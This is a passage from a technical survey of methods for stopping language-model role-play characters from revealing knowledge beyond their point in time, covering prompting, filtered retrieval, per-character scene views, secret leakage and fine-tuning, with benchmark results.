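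Llama 3.3 70B averaged 72.0% with the basic cutoff prompt and 89.5% with both recall prompts. With the basic prompt, it scored lowest (67.3%) when the cutoff fell in the year of the event and highest (74.9%) when the cutoff fell nine years earlier. With both recall prompts, it scored close to 90% however many years separated the cutoff from the event. But the reported scores don't include cutoffs after the event, when the correct answer is "Yes", so a model that always said "No" would score 100%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model saying "No" more often, whatever the event. A builder who adopts the recall prompts should also test the model on events that the character ought to remember.

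### How reasoning can bring back forbidden facts

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score on the questions about consequences. Asai and colleagues suggest that when a model reasons freely, it recalls facts related to the question, including some from after the cutoff. Once the model writes such a fact into its context, an answer based on that fact becomes more likely.

One example question is when YouTube's Partner Program, which shares advertising income with video makers, was launched. The cutoff is 2005, so the model should use no knowledge from after 2004. When it reasoned step by step, it wrote that YouTube began in 2005 and launched the program in 2007, and then chose 2007. With Self-Recall it chose "Never launched", which the test counts as correct, although a character living in 2004 ought to ask what YouTube is.

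Narrative-Experts also makes the model recall forbidden scenes in detail, but in a separate call. The final call receives only a short hint, so the description of the scene never enters the context for the character's reply. A builder can use the same arrangement for a historical figure by having the model reason about dates in a separate call.

Reasoning can also help. On the 900 dated events, the step-by-step prompt raised Llama's average from 72.0% to 82.2%, probably because those questions name the event and the model only has to compare two dates. Models trained to reason at length may also do better on questions about consequences. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of these questions and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 15% for DeepSeek-V3. Perhaps these reasoning models have learned to check a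 remembered fact against the instructions before using it, and a general request to think step by step doesn't prompt that check.

However, *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) compared 24 models on six role-playing tests and found that step-by-step reasoning could make their performances worse. It also concluded that reasoning models are unsuitable for role-play. Those tests are from early 2025 and cover role-play in general, so they don't show whether a current reasoning model would reveal more or less knowledge that its character shouldn't have.

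### Using the recall prompts with a character

None of these cutoff tests used named characters. The prompts addressed the model as itself and asked it to choose among options or define something, so it never had to sound like Marie Curie, for example, while keeping to the knowledge of her time. Playing a role adds demands that could make the instruction less effective, and in the study of presidents it also distorted the models' handling of dates.

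The nearest evidence for characters comes from a check in which GPT-4o played the historical characters in CHARM. It first said whether the character knew a modern person, then abstained on 80.6% of the questions about such people. As a simple remedy, Han and colleagues propose having the model state the limits of the character's knowledge before it answers. The model can write this statement in output hidden from the user, because having Curie announce her own cutoff date would spoil the scene. For Harry, the statement could say that it is the end of his first year and he knows nothing of later years.

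*Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) describes a related method for characters. The model first writes down memories connected to the question and uses them to look up passages about the character. It then criticizes the question, which is meant to expose false premises before the character accepts them. This could help when users misremember a plot, because GPT-4 Turbo often went along with such mistakes.

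### Later knowledge that shapes an answer without appearing in it

A model may use its knowledge of a later event even when its character never mentions that event. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions. They told nine models to use only what was known before January 2023 and asked how probable each event was. For 201 of the questions, the outcome was settled before the earliest training cutoff among the models, so the models had probably seen it. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen the outcomes.

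The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an event happened, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so a lower score is better. A model that ignored what it had learned after the cutoff should do about equally well on both groups of questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups.

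Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups, with errors of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the second group was not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended before those events, had an error of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data covered most or all of that period, had an error of 0.136, although it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on events after both models' training data ended.

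The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this advantage. When the prompt asked for reasoning as well as a cutoff, more than 98% of the explanations contained no reference to later information, so a judge who looks only for later facts in the text would pass nearly all of them. Reasoning models referred to later information slightly less often than the others but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067.

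The instruction also worked less well for prominent events. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and international affairs. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage makes outcomes harder to suppress. If so, wars and elections are among the hardest subjects to keep free of later knowledge, and users are especially likely to raise them with a historical figure.

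A museum visitor may not mind if a character predicts the future a little too well, but a researcher who simulates people of 1913 has to check for this. One way is to ask the character for many predictions and compare them with forecasts published at the time. If the character's predictions are right much more often, the model is probably using knowledge of what happened later, even if the character keeps to the language of 1913.

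## Controlling the text the model is given

A builder can leave what the character shouldn't know out of the context instead of asking the model to ignore it. This matters most for systems that use retrieval, because a search selects what the model reads before each reply. The passage most relevant to a question may come from a chapter the character hasn't reached yet.

### Retrieval with and without a time limit

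Ahn and colleagues tested retrieval on the same 600 TIMECHARA questions they used for their prompts. For each question, a search selected up to six paragraphs from the novels that were close in meaning and added them after the question. One version searched the whole series, and the other searched only the text up to the character's moment. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4 Turbo's replies that passed.

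| Question type | No retrieval | Whole series | Up to the character's moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 46.5 | 33.5 | 50.0 |
| Past-absence | 75.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 |
| Past-presence | 90.0 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Past-only, true premise | 74.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| Past-only, false premise | 44.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 |

Searching the whole series made GPT-4 Turbo fail 26 more of the 200 future questions, because the search retrieves the paragraphs closest in meaning to the question. For a question about the enchanted car's flight, those paragraphs describe the flight, which a first-year Harry shouldn't know about. The prompt still told the model not to mention later events, but that instruction wasn't enough to offset six paragraphs describing a later event.

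The time limit removed this harm but brought little further improvement. The rise from 46.5% to 50.0% is no larger than the standard error, and GPT-4o's rise from 46.0% to 51.0% could also be due to chance. Both models still failed about half of the future questions when the search returned nothing from later in the story. Apart from what the question itself revealed, the later facts in those replies must have come from the models' weights.

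Retrieval helped more with questions about the past. When the search was limited to text up to the character's point in the story, GPT-4 Turbo passed 60% of the questions with a false premise, up from 44%, probably because it could compare the user's account with the text. GPT-3.5 and Mistral each gained about 14 points on past-only questions. Developers whose users often misremember the plot have good reason to use retrieval, provided they limit the search in this way.

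A search limited by time can still return events that the character missed. On the evening of Christmas Day in Hermione's first year, a model playing her could be given the passage in which Harry unwraps the Invisibility Cloak, because it has already happened, although she wasn't there. On questions about events the character had missed, the time-limited search made no difference to GPT-4o's score, while Mistral's fell from 53% to 44%. Mistral may have retold the passages as if the character had been there, but a drop of that size on 100 questions could be chance.

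Ahn and colleagues got their best results by combining the time-limited search with Narrative-Experts, their method of dating the event in a separate call. With both methods, GPT-4o passed 95.5% of the future questions and 79.5% of the past-only ones. It averaged 87.5%, compared with 82.2% for Narrative-Experts alone and 69.5% for the time-limited search alone.

In the combined method, the calls that date the event and list who was there can use passages from the whole series. The call that writes the character's reply receives only the earlier passages, or none if the event lies in the future. Later passages could give the character knowledge it should not have, but they help to date the event. With them, Mistral recognised 63.5% of future events as future, up from 30.5%. GPT-3.5 recognised 89.5% but passed only 46.0% of the future questions.

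### Searching only what the character could know

Like any cutoff date, a time limit on search lets through secrets and events that the character missed. Tang and colleagues' system, ReverieMem, also filters by character. It uses the records described earlier, which tag each fact from a novel with the characters who could know it.

The preparation happens once for each book:

1. A language model divides the novel into scenes and notes whether each main character is active, silent or only mentioned.
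2. For every character who is present, it writes a first-person summary of what the character did, felt, noticed and inferred. It does this without access to later text. Dr Watson's summary of his first scene covers his lunch with Stamford, the blood test that Holmes demonstrates in the laboratory, and his surprise when Holmes deduces that he has been in Afghanistan.
3. It extracts single facts and tags them according to the four routes described earlier.
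4. It collects examples of how each character speaks in different moods. Holmes has fifty such patterns, from shouting with joy to flat detachment. They affect how he says something but not what he knows.

For the eight books, this produced 12,468 facts and covered 50 characters in 360 scenes.

When a user asks a question, the system first searches the character's own scene summaries. The model reads the closest matches and writes a more specific question about whatever detail is missing. A second search looks for that detail only among the facts tagged for this character. The system repeats this step until it has enough for an answer or reaches a fixed number of rounds. In a final call, the model writes one to three sentences in the character's voice, with instructions to use only the memories and facts it has received and to admit in character when they don't contain an answer. In the tests,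 both searches also left out anything from after the moment of the question.

Suppose a user asks Inspector Lestrade, at the end of chapter three, what Gregson's messenger used to do for a living. Holmes worked out at Baker Street that the man was a retired sergeant of Marines, but Lestrade wasn't there and has no summary of that scene. The fact doesn't carry Lestrade's tag either, so the search can't return it, however the model phrases its follow-up questions. The final call contains nothing about the sergeant, and Lestrade should say he doesn't know.

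### What the tags contribute

Tang and colleagues tested ReverieMem on KBF-QA, their multiple-choice test of recall and refusal. Every system in the table used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. BookWorld, an earlier system that builds characters from novels, had the highest KBF of the six methods they compared with ReverieMem. The last four rows show ReverieMem with one part removed or altered.

| System | Recall (%) | Refusal (%) | KBF (%) |
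|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile, no retrieval | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| BookWorld | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Without scene summaries | 79.6 | 47.0 | 60.9 |
| Without tagged facts | 10.8 | 93.1 | 17.8 |
| Same facts, tags ignored | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Same facts, tags randomised | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |

Ordinary retrieval had the same trade-off as in TIMECHARA. Compared with a character profile alone, it raised recall from 36.4% to 63.8% but cut correct refusals from 38.2% to 10.0%. ReverieMem had slightly better recall than ordinary retrieval and correctly refused eight times as often.

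The tags explain much of this improvement, but not all. When the researchers kept the same facts but had the search ignore the tags, the refusal score fell from 81.2% to 49.8%. That is still 40 points above ordinary retrieval, so other features, such as the first-person summaries or the instruction to admit gaps, must also help. Recall also fell, from 68.1% to 55.0%, perhaps because facts meant for other characters crowded out those needed to answer the question.

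Randomised tags hid many of the character's own facts, and recall dropped to 30.5%. The refusal score stayed high, at 77.2%, because a character tends to refuse when the search finds nothing useful. Without any tagged facts, ReverieMem refused so often that its recall was about half that of random guessing.

The scene summaries make the character more cautious. Without them, recall rose to 79.6% but refusal fell to 47.0%. Even the complete system failed nearly a third of the questions the character could have answered. For a teacher whose pupils want to hear about Phileas Fogg's journey, those failures may matter more than a few leaks.

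The refusal score of 81.2% depends on tags that the researchers checked by hand. The tags that restrict the search follow the same labelling scheme that decides which questions the character should refuse, so the score partly measures whether the system follows its own labels. If the scheme wrongly excludes Dr Seward from a fact, ReverieMem withholds the fact and KBF-QA counts the refusal as correct. The score therefore doesn't show how well the labels match the novel. Tang and colleagues tested only checked tags and random ones, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a builder would lose with tags that a language model wrote and nobody reviewed.

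Missing tags are likely to cause errors. The entry for Drebber's journey to Euston Station doesn't tag Lestrade, although he has heard about it by chapter seven. The summary of the scene in which Lestrade discusses the journey may still supply the fact, which is a good reason to keep both stores. The extra steps also make replies slower, at 6.4 seconds each for ReverieMem compared with 3.0 seconds for a model with only a character profile.

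*MemRole* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that needs no tags on individual facts. A character's memories come only from earlier scenes in which the character was present, and a language model rewrites each one from that character's point of view. This is easier to check, because a reader only has to confirm who was present in each scene. But it leaves out what Lestrade would have learned from colleagues between scenes.

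The same researchers point out that role-play prompts often introduce the scene and state the character's motives, which may give away what the character will decide, and that no search filter can prevent this. They removed such passages from their own prompts. Character sheets copied from a fan encyclopaedia need the same editing, since a line about Harry's early shyness with "his future wife" reveals the marriage to the model in every conversation.

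### Secrets in the scene record

Games and simulations often give the model a record of the whole scene, including events the character didn't perceive. Zhang measured the effect of this with 480 scenes, each paired with a version that differs only in the fact hidden from the character.

In one scene, a volunteer named Mira Sen is near Alex, who says a glove is in the church. The record marks this speech as inaudible to Mira. In the twin scene, Alex instead says a broom is in the stairwell. A companion then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and where it is. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had her report hearing about the glove in one version and the broom in the other. In a separate call, the same model correctly answered that Mira hadn't heard Alex.

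Mira's answer changed with the hidden fact, so it can't have been a lucky guess. Zhang's measure of leaks, net use, subtracts lucky guesses. It would be 100 points if every reply used the secret and none named the twin's secret, and about zero if the characters were only guessing.

Zhang ran the scenes on 11 models that anyone can download, none larger than 40 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Net use averaged 66.7 points for speech in a language that the character didn't know, when the record listed only the languages the character did know. For English speech that the record marked as inaudible, it was 72.2 points. None of the 11 models scored below 45 in either case. A further set of scenes with invented characters covered four kinds of hidden event:

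- speech that the character couldn't hear: 74.7 points
- private messages to someone else: 72.0 points
- actions out of the character's sight: 60.6 points
- speech in an unknown language: 35.6 points

These leaks didn't usually come from misreading the record. Ten of the 11 models could say whether the character understood the foreign speech in at least 87% of scenes, and net use in the scenes they read correctly was 68.4 points. In CHARM, Han and colleagues found the same gap between recognising a boundary and keeping to it. Sometimes a character recognises the boundary and crosses it in the same reply, as when one said the others were talking about an envelope, complained of not understanding a word, and then mentioned a parking lot.

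Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the others had said, and still about 50 points when the companion asked only what to do next. Secrets also affected what characters did. With four of the models, the character had to choose between two places to search, and changing the hidden fact to name one place made the character 49 to 63 points more likely to choose it. A tester therefore has to check actions as well as dialogue, because a guard in a stealth game can use a secret by walking straight to the player's hiding place.

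### Results for commercial models

Zhang also tested six commercial models, each at the lowest reasoning level it allowed. The first two columns give net use in points. Permitted use is the percentage of replies that used the same kind of information when the character could hear and understand it. The last column shows how net use of unheard speech changed when Zhang altered the prompt's format.

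| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Permitted use | Effect of format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3 | 0.0 → 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7 | 0.0 → 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99.0 | 0.5 → 13.0 |

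Five of the six models rarely used what the character couldn't know, and all six used nearly everything the character could know. Size alone doesn't explain this, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model that anyone can download, scored much like the small ones, with 71.2 points for unknown languages and 78.3 for unheard speech.

With reasoning at a high setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use of speech in a language the character didn't know fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points, with no loss of permitted use. Reasoning did little for most of the downloadable models. Average net use across seven of them barely changed, and GLM-4.7-Flash's worsened from 63 to 89 points. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the character didn't know the language, then gave the location of the missing wallet in its reply anyway.

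Zhang tested the effect of format to explain a discrepancy between two groups of scenes. Gemma-4-31B had a net use of 51 points for unheard speech in the first group but only 4 points in a later one, although the record marked the speech as inaudible in both. The groups differed in their general instructions, character sheet, layout of the record and wording of the question. Zhang put these features from the first group into the later prompts, one at a time and then all together.

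Different models reacted to different changes in the text, none of which altered what the character could hear. Changing the layout of the record alone raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. Qwen3.8-27B barely reacted to the layout, but using the other character sheet raised its net use from 9 to 68. For Falcon-H1-34B, changing the wording of the question was enough to bring net use to 100.

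Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at zero when Zhang changed only the layout or only the character sheet, but reached 21.4 points when Zhang changed all four features together. Tests that changed one feature at a time would have missed this effect.

### Three ways to filter a scene

Zhang compared three ways of narrowing the scene to what the character perceives. With the *list-first prompt*, the model lists what the character can perceive and understand at that moment, then answers from the list. With *self-filtering*, the model first reduces the scene to what the character has access to. With the *character view*, ordinary software filters the scene before the model receives anything, using the record's information about who can hear, see and understand what.

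The list-first prompt cut net use by 64.7% on average in the first group of scenes and had little effect on permitted use. Its success depended on the accuracy of the list. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B, wrote accurate lists and then leaked almost nothing. But GLM-4.7-Flash put the secret into 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and six models listed speech as heard in 39% to 93% of the cases where the character couldn't hear it. Once the secret is on the list, the prompt tells the model to use it, so a developer using this method needs a program to check the list before the character speaks.

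Zhang tested the other two methods on six downloadable models. Each cell of the table lists net use in points, followed by permitted use as a percentage.

| Hidden event | Full record | Self-filtering | Character view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unheard speech | 57.2 / 89.7 | 47.7 / 93.5 | 0.1 / 89.0 |
| Unknown language | 31.0 / 91.5 | 2.0 / 62.9 | −0.1 / 87.8 |
| Unseen action | 45.7 / 79.3 | 22.2 / 81.5 | −0.1 / 80.5 |
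| Private message | 56.8 / 94.2 | 4.8 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 90.9 |

For foreign speech and private messages, self-filtering removed much of what the character was entitled to know along with the secrets. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to the statement that Casey had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese, and its permitted use fell from 86% to zero. For unheard speech, self-filtering let most of the secrets through.

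The character view stopped the leaks in every category. Across all 11 downloadable models and all four kinds of event, it reduced average net use from 60.7 points to zero, while permitted use rose by 0.6 points. It also stopped hidden facts from influencing where the characters searched.

This method replaces a hidden event with whatever the character could still notice. A character who doesn't see where Alex hides the glove learns only that Alex appeared to put something away. Deleting the event prevents the leak equally well, but it also removes what the character should have noticed. In tests on four models, characters mentioned the visible part of an event in 100% of replies with this method and 32% with deletion.

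The software can build this view only if the record is right about what each character perceives. A game engine usually has that information because it already tracks walls, distances and languages. For a novel, someone has to extract it from the text, which raises the problem of checking tags again. Zhang's scenes were short and contained one secret each, so they don't show how well the method works in a long scene where a dozen characters overhear fragments of each other's conversations.

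The character view also requires a separate call for each character. *Is this the real life?* (2024) compares two ways of simulating a conversation. In one, a single model receives everyone's secrets and goals and writes the whole exchange. In the other, separate agents each receive only their own information. The single call is simpler and cheaper, but its context must contain every secret in the scene, so the model has the suspect's secrets when it writes the detective's lines.

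### Characters who have a secret to keep

Some secrets have to stay in the context because the character knows them. When a player questions the cab driver Jefferson Hope, for example, Hope has to remember killing Drebber and hide it. The model has to use the fact to decide what to avoid saying, and an instruction not to reveal it may not be enough.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but when the secret was "violin", one story described a slender stringed instrument of warm amber wood. A language model then read two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret. It was right 79.3% of the time for stories by Llama 4 and 78.1% for those by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing.

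When models were given a stricter instruction to avoid all related themes and images, they wrote so far from the secret that the reader now tended to choose the wrong story. Anyone who noticed this could often recover the secret by reversing the reader's choice. For example, a model hiding "patience" wrote about a man who smashed a plate and drove off at ninety miles an hour. A Hope who talks about everything except cabs could arouse suspicion in the same way.

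*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's harmless replies carry some information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. Zhang's scoring program looks for names of objects and places, so it would miss hints of this kind, and a score near zero doesn't rule them out.

Models seem more likely to leak a secret in longer text. In Holtzman and West's tests, jokes of about a dozen words revealed nothing, partly because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. Stories of about 450 words leaked because they required many choices of setting and imagery. A suspect who answers in one or two sentences probably reveals less than one who makes speeches, although nobody measured this with characters in conversation. Adding the secret to the context only in scenes where the character needs it also helps.

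These results also suggest caution about listing forbidden facts in the prompt. An instruction such as "Do not mention that you will marry Ginny" puts the marriage into the context of every reply, where it can influence how Harry talks about her. It is safer to put the list in a separate program that checks the finished reply, so that the model writing Harry's lines never reads the list.

### What remains in the weights

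Zhang's zero-leakage result applies to secrets that exist only in the context. Filtering the context does not remove what the model learned about Harry's marriage in training.

This matters a great deal for a famous series, since GPT-4o still failed 49% of the future questions with the time-limited search in TIMECHARA. The results for ReverieMem are harder to interpret. It wrongly answered 18.8% of the questions that the character should have refused, but Tang and colleagues don't separate answers it may have recalled from the novel, inferred from permitted facts, or guessed.

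How much of a book remains in a model's weights depends on the book and the model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covers 200 books and 14 models, and most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A model can learn a novel's plot without memorising its sentences, so out-of-character knowledge can still be a problem with less famous novels, but controlling the context should work better for them.

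A quick way to estimate the remaining risk is to give the model only the character's name and point in time, with no biography or retrieved text, and ask about later events. Filtering the context cannot remove any knowledge the model reveals in this test. If it reveals none, the builder should still ask the same questions out of character, because a model that is good at staying in role may still break role later in a long conversation.

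Names add to the problem because they lead the model to recall the story. *ACTOR* (2026), which presents a system for playing literary characters, found that all the models it tested became more accurate when the prompt included book titles and character names. Hiding the names might therefore weaken the model's recall of later events. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) describes a testing method in which a program replaces the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder and restores it after the model replies.

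The replacement in that study covered only the character being played. A model playing an unnamed boy whose best friends are Ron and Hermione can easily identify him as Harry Potter. To hide the story, a developer would also have to rename the friends, the school and the spells, and apply the same changes to everything the user types. The model would then have to take the character's voice and history from the profile and scenes in the prompt, because it could no longer draw on what it had learned about Harry Potter.

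## Suppressing what the model already knows by training, thresholds and steering

A builder can deal with knowledge in the weights by training the model further, checking its claims before the user reads them, or altering its activations while it answers. The methods below make the model less likely to state a fact, but nobody has shown that any of them deletes it. Sometimes they also make the character remember less of what it should know.

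A builder can check whether a fact is still in the weights by asking for it again with the model in another role, as Han and colleagues did in CHARM.

### A separate model for each character

With Character-LLM, Shao and colleagues made an early attempt to train character hallucination away. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, for each of nine characters. Nobody has transcripts of Cleopatra's life, so GPT-3.5 wrote some:

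1. The researchers took the character's Wikipedia page and divided it into passages.
2. For each passage, GPT-3.5 listed several scenes that had probably taken place, with a location and a short background.
3. GPT-3.5 expanded each scene into a script with dialogue and the private thoughts of the main character only.

Each character received between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes, averaging 13 turns each. The researchers added fewer than 100 *protective scenes* per character, in which someone keeps asking about things that don't fit the character's identity and the character is baffled. Training one character took about an hour on eight high-end processors.

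GPT-3.5 then graded interviews with the characters from 1 to 7 on memory, values, personality, hallucination and stability over a long conversation. The trained characters beat two general chatbots built on the same LLaMA model on everything except values, and did about as well as ChatGPT. But few of the questions concerned the future, and GPT-3.5 had also generated the training scenes.

The evidence for the protective scenes themselves consists of sample replies. Asked how to write a sorting program in Python, a model trained to play Beethoven without those scenes answered the question, while one trained with them said it didn't understand and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT, playing Beethoven, said it had never heard of Python, but then compared arranging notes with arranging elements in a sorting algorithm.

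Shao and colleagues describe the trained characters as pretending to be unaware, which seems accurate. LLaMA had learned about programming before this training, and a few dozen scenes in which a character is baffled give it a new way to respond without erasing what it learned. The researchers didn't test whether the knowledge remained.

The invented scenes can also give a character false memories. In a sample reply that the researchers praise for its emotional detail, the trained Beethoven says that his mother worked as a seamstress in Vienna and helped him during his early years there. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna.

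This approach is impractical for point-in-time role-play. TIMECHARA has 219 combinations of character and moment, and training a separate 7B model for each would take about nine days in total on the same equipment and fill roughly three terabytes. Each model would also need its own protective scenes, because a fifth-year Harry has to be baffled by the events of his sixth year, which a sixth-year Harry has to remember. Questions about Python are much easier to write, because the same ones work for Beethoven at any age.

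### Mistakes in the training data

Training of this kind depends on the model that writes the scenes. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* introduces RoleKE-Bench, which tests whether a model notices when a question contains something wrong for the character. The benchmark uses the same nine characters as Character-LLM. GPT-4o made two flawed versions of each of 495 true memories, for 990 questions in total.

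One version contains a mistake that the character could correct. For example, Beethoven is asked whether he remembers his friend Karl Amenda teaching him the violin and viola, but his teacher was actually a relative, Franz Rovantini. The other version contains something the character could not know. Martin Luther King is asked whether he is the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python.

None of the 21 models tested caught more than 65% of either the mistakes that the character could correct or the things beyond the character's knowledge. GPT-4o caught 44% of the first kind and 52% of the second. It did worst, at 24%, when the question assumed that the character had an opinion or feeling about something he couldn't know. GPT-3.5 caught about a quarter of each kind.

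If a model like GPT-3.5 writes the training conversations, a mistake in a question will usually go uncorrected, and the character will learn it as a memory. The character will learn out-of-character knowledge the same way. GPT-3.5, playing Isaac Newton, denied that Marie Curie was a scientist of his time but still showed knowledge of her work, and a model trained on that reply to play Newton would learn to do the same. The researchers didn't train characters on flawed data, so it is unknown how much harm such data would do.

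The grading is strict. Llama 3 8B, playing King, replied that he was not the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and named his real father. The researchers count this as a failure because King shows no surprise at the name. A more lenient judge could pass it, since the reply adds nothing about Python that wasn't in the question.

Four worked examples raised GPT-3.5's score on things beyond the character's knowledge from 25% to 61%, and retrieval raised its score on mistakes the character could correct from 24% to 47%. The full method of recall, lookup and criticism described earlier reached an average of 80%. Builders could use it to screen training conversations, but they would also need to test it on questions without errors, because every question in RoleKE-Bench contains one.

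### Training a model to decline

A single model can learn to decline questions when playing many different characters. In *ERABAL*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models with questions close to the edge of a character's knowledge. GPT-4 takes a fact from the character's encyclopaedia page, changes a detail and writes a question that assumes the false version. If the page says that Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, the question might ask what she misses about her childhood in Kraków. GPT-4 then writes a good reply based on the true fact and a bad one based on the false fact.

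The researchers first fine-tuned models on the good replies, then used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of replies. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a reply, p₀ is the probability before this stage, β sets how closely the model should stay to its earlier behaviour, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one. The model can lower the loss without losing a fact, by becoming less likely to use it in such a reply.

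The training set had 190 characters and 16,932 conversations. On a separate test, Baichuan2-13B's accuracy at declining out-of-character questions rose from 72% to 84% after fine-tuning and to 88% after the preference stage. Mistral 7B's rose from 77% to 85% and then to 89%. Both models' scores for accurate knowledge of their characters also rose. On the same test, Character-LLM declined correctly 77% of the time and GPT-4 85%.

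GPT-4 wrote the training conversations and judged the results, which may have favoured models that had learned its style. The method gives the model more practice at correcting errors about a character's past than at being ignorant of the future. The results don't show whether a model trained to play Harry would deny knowing about next year's events.

Role-play training can also damage abilities unrelated to the character. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning that raised one model's score for handling adversarial conversations from 42.5 to 73.5 but significantly harmed its general abilities as an agent. The refusals in that case concerned risky topics rather than knowledge from after the character's time. A game character that must also use tools or plan actions needs testing on those tasks after such training.

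### Rewarding knowledge and style separately

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In role-play, a single score can hide a conflict, because long, organised answers tend to earn good marks for knowledge but often don't sound like the character.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MOA*, had GPT-4o give separate marks for basic dialogue, knowledge of the character and style. Suppose one reply gets marks of 1, 0 and 1, and another gets 0, 1 and 1. Their totals are equal, so ordinary training would reinforce both equally, although the first got the character's knowledge wrong. MOA compares each average mark with its recent trend and gives more weight to whichever is improving fastest:

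w_d = exp(βu_d) / Σ exp(βu_j)

The subscript d stands for one of the three marks, u_d is how far that mark's average exceeds the trend, and β controls how strongly the weights favour the leading mark. MOA then drops replies that have a high total but do poorly on the leading mark, so that a stylish reply with the wrong knowledge doesn't count as a success when knowledge is the leading mark.

An 8B model trained this way scored 0.67 on RoleMRC, a role-playing test that includes a score for staying within the character's knowledge. The same model scored 0.49 after fine-tuning alone and 0.51 with ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 0.46 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.50.

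The comparison with commercial models favors MOA, because half of the questions used for its reinforcement learning came from RoleMRC's own training data. The knowledge mark also rewards consistency and good use of what the character knows. The single test score doesn't separate correct answers from correct refusals, so any loss in recall is unknown.

### Checking each claim against the model's confidence

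Another option is to let the model write freely and remove doubtful claims afterwards. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, present a method called RoleFact:

1. A search finds relevant passages from the story's script, and the model drafts a reply in character.
2. The model splits the draft into single factual claims.
3. The model checks each claim against the passages and keeps those they support.
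4. For every other claim, the model answers m times whether the story supports it. If it says yes k times, the claim stays only if k/m ≥ t.
5. The model rewrites the reply without the rejected claims, and may correct a false assumption in the question.

The researchers set the threshold t at 0.6 after trying different values on a separate set of questions. If the model answers five times, a claim needs at least three yeses to pass. A lower threshold lets through more of the model's own memory, which makes replies more informative but leaks more about the future.

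They tested RoleFact on interviews with characters from films and plays. The adversarial questions mix up different stories. For example, one asks Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock of *Star Trek* influenced him. The table gives GPT-3.5's results on these questions.

| Version | Claims that were supported | Supported claims per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 61% | 3.8 |
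| Keep only claims found in the passages | 65% | 2.8 |
| RoleFact | 72% | 3.7 |

The improvement from 61% to 72% is a relative gain of 18%, and the character said almost as much as before. A stricter version that removed everything the passages didn't support also lost about a quarter of the supported claims. Human readers thought it sounded less like the character and rated its style 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for RoleFact.

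In interviews about particular scenes, claims that revealed the future fell by 44%, from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies. When the character had to continue a dialogue from the script, they fell from 57.2 to 38.5. In one example, Harry, who has just joined his school house, is asked what a look from his teacher Snape means. The draft reply mentions guilt, a prophecy and Snape's final actions. With RoleFact, Harry says that Snape seems to dislike and suspect him.

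But RoleFact's confidence check has a serious weakness with famous stories. It measures how sure the model is that a claim is true in the story as a whole, without mentioning the character's position in it. A model with good recall of *Harry Potter* would answer yes every time to "Harry marries Ginny", so the claim would pass at any threshold, even if Harry has not learned it yet. The check probably reduced leaks because many of the drafts' claims about later events were vague or uncertain.

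A builder could instead ask whether Harry could know the claim by the end of his first year, but Sadeq and colleagues didn't test that wording. The check also takes time. A reply with six claims, three of which need five confidence checks each, would take 24 model calls if each check were run separately.

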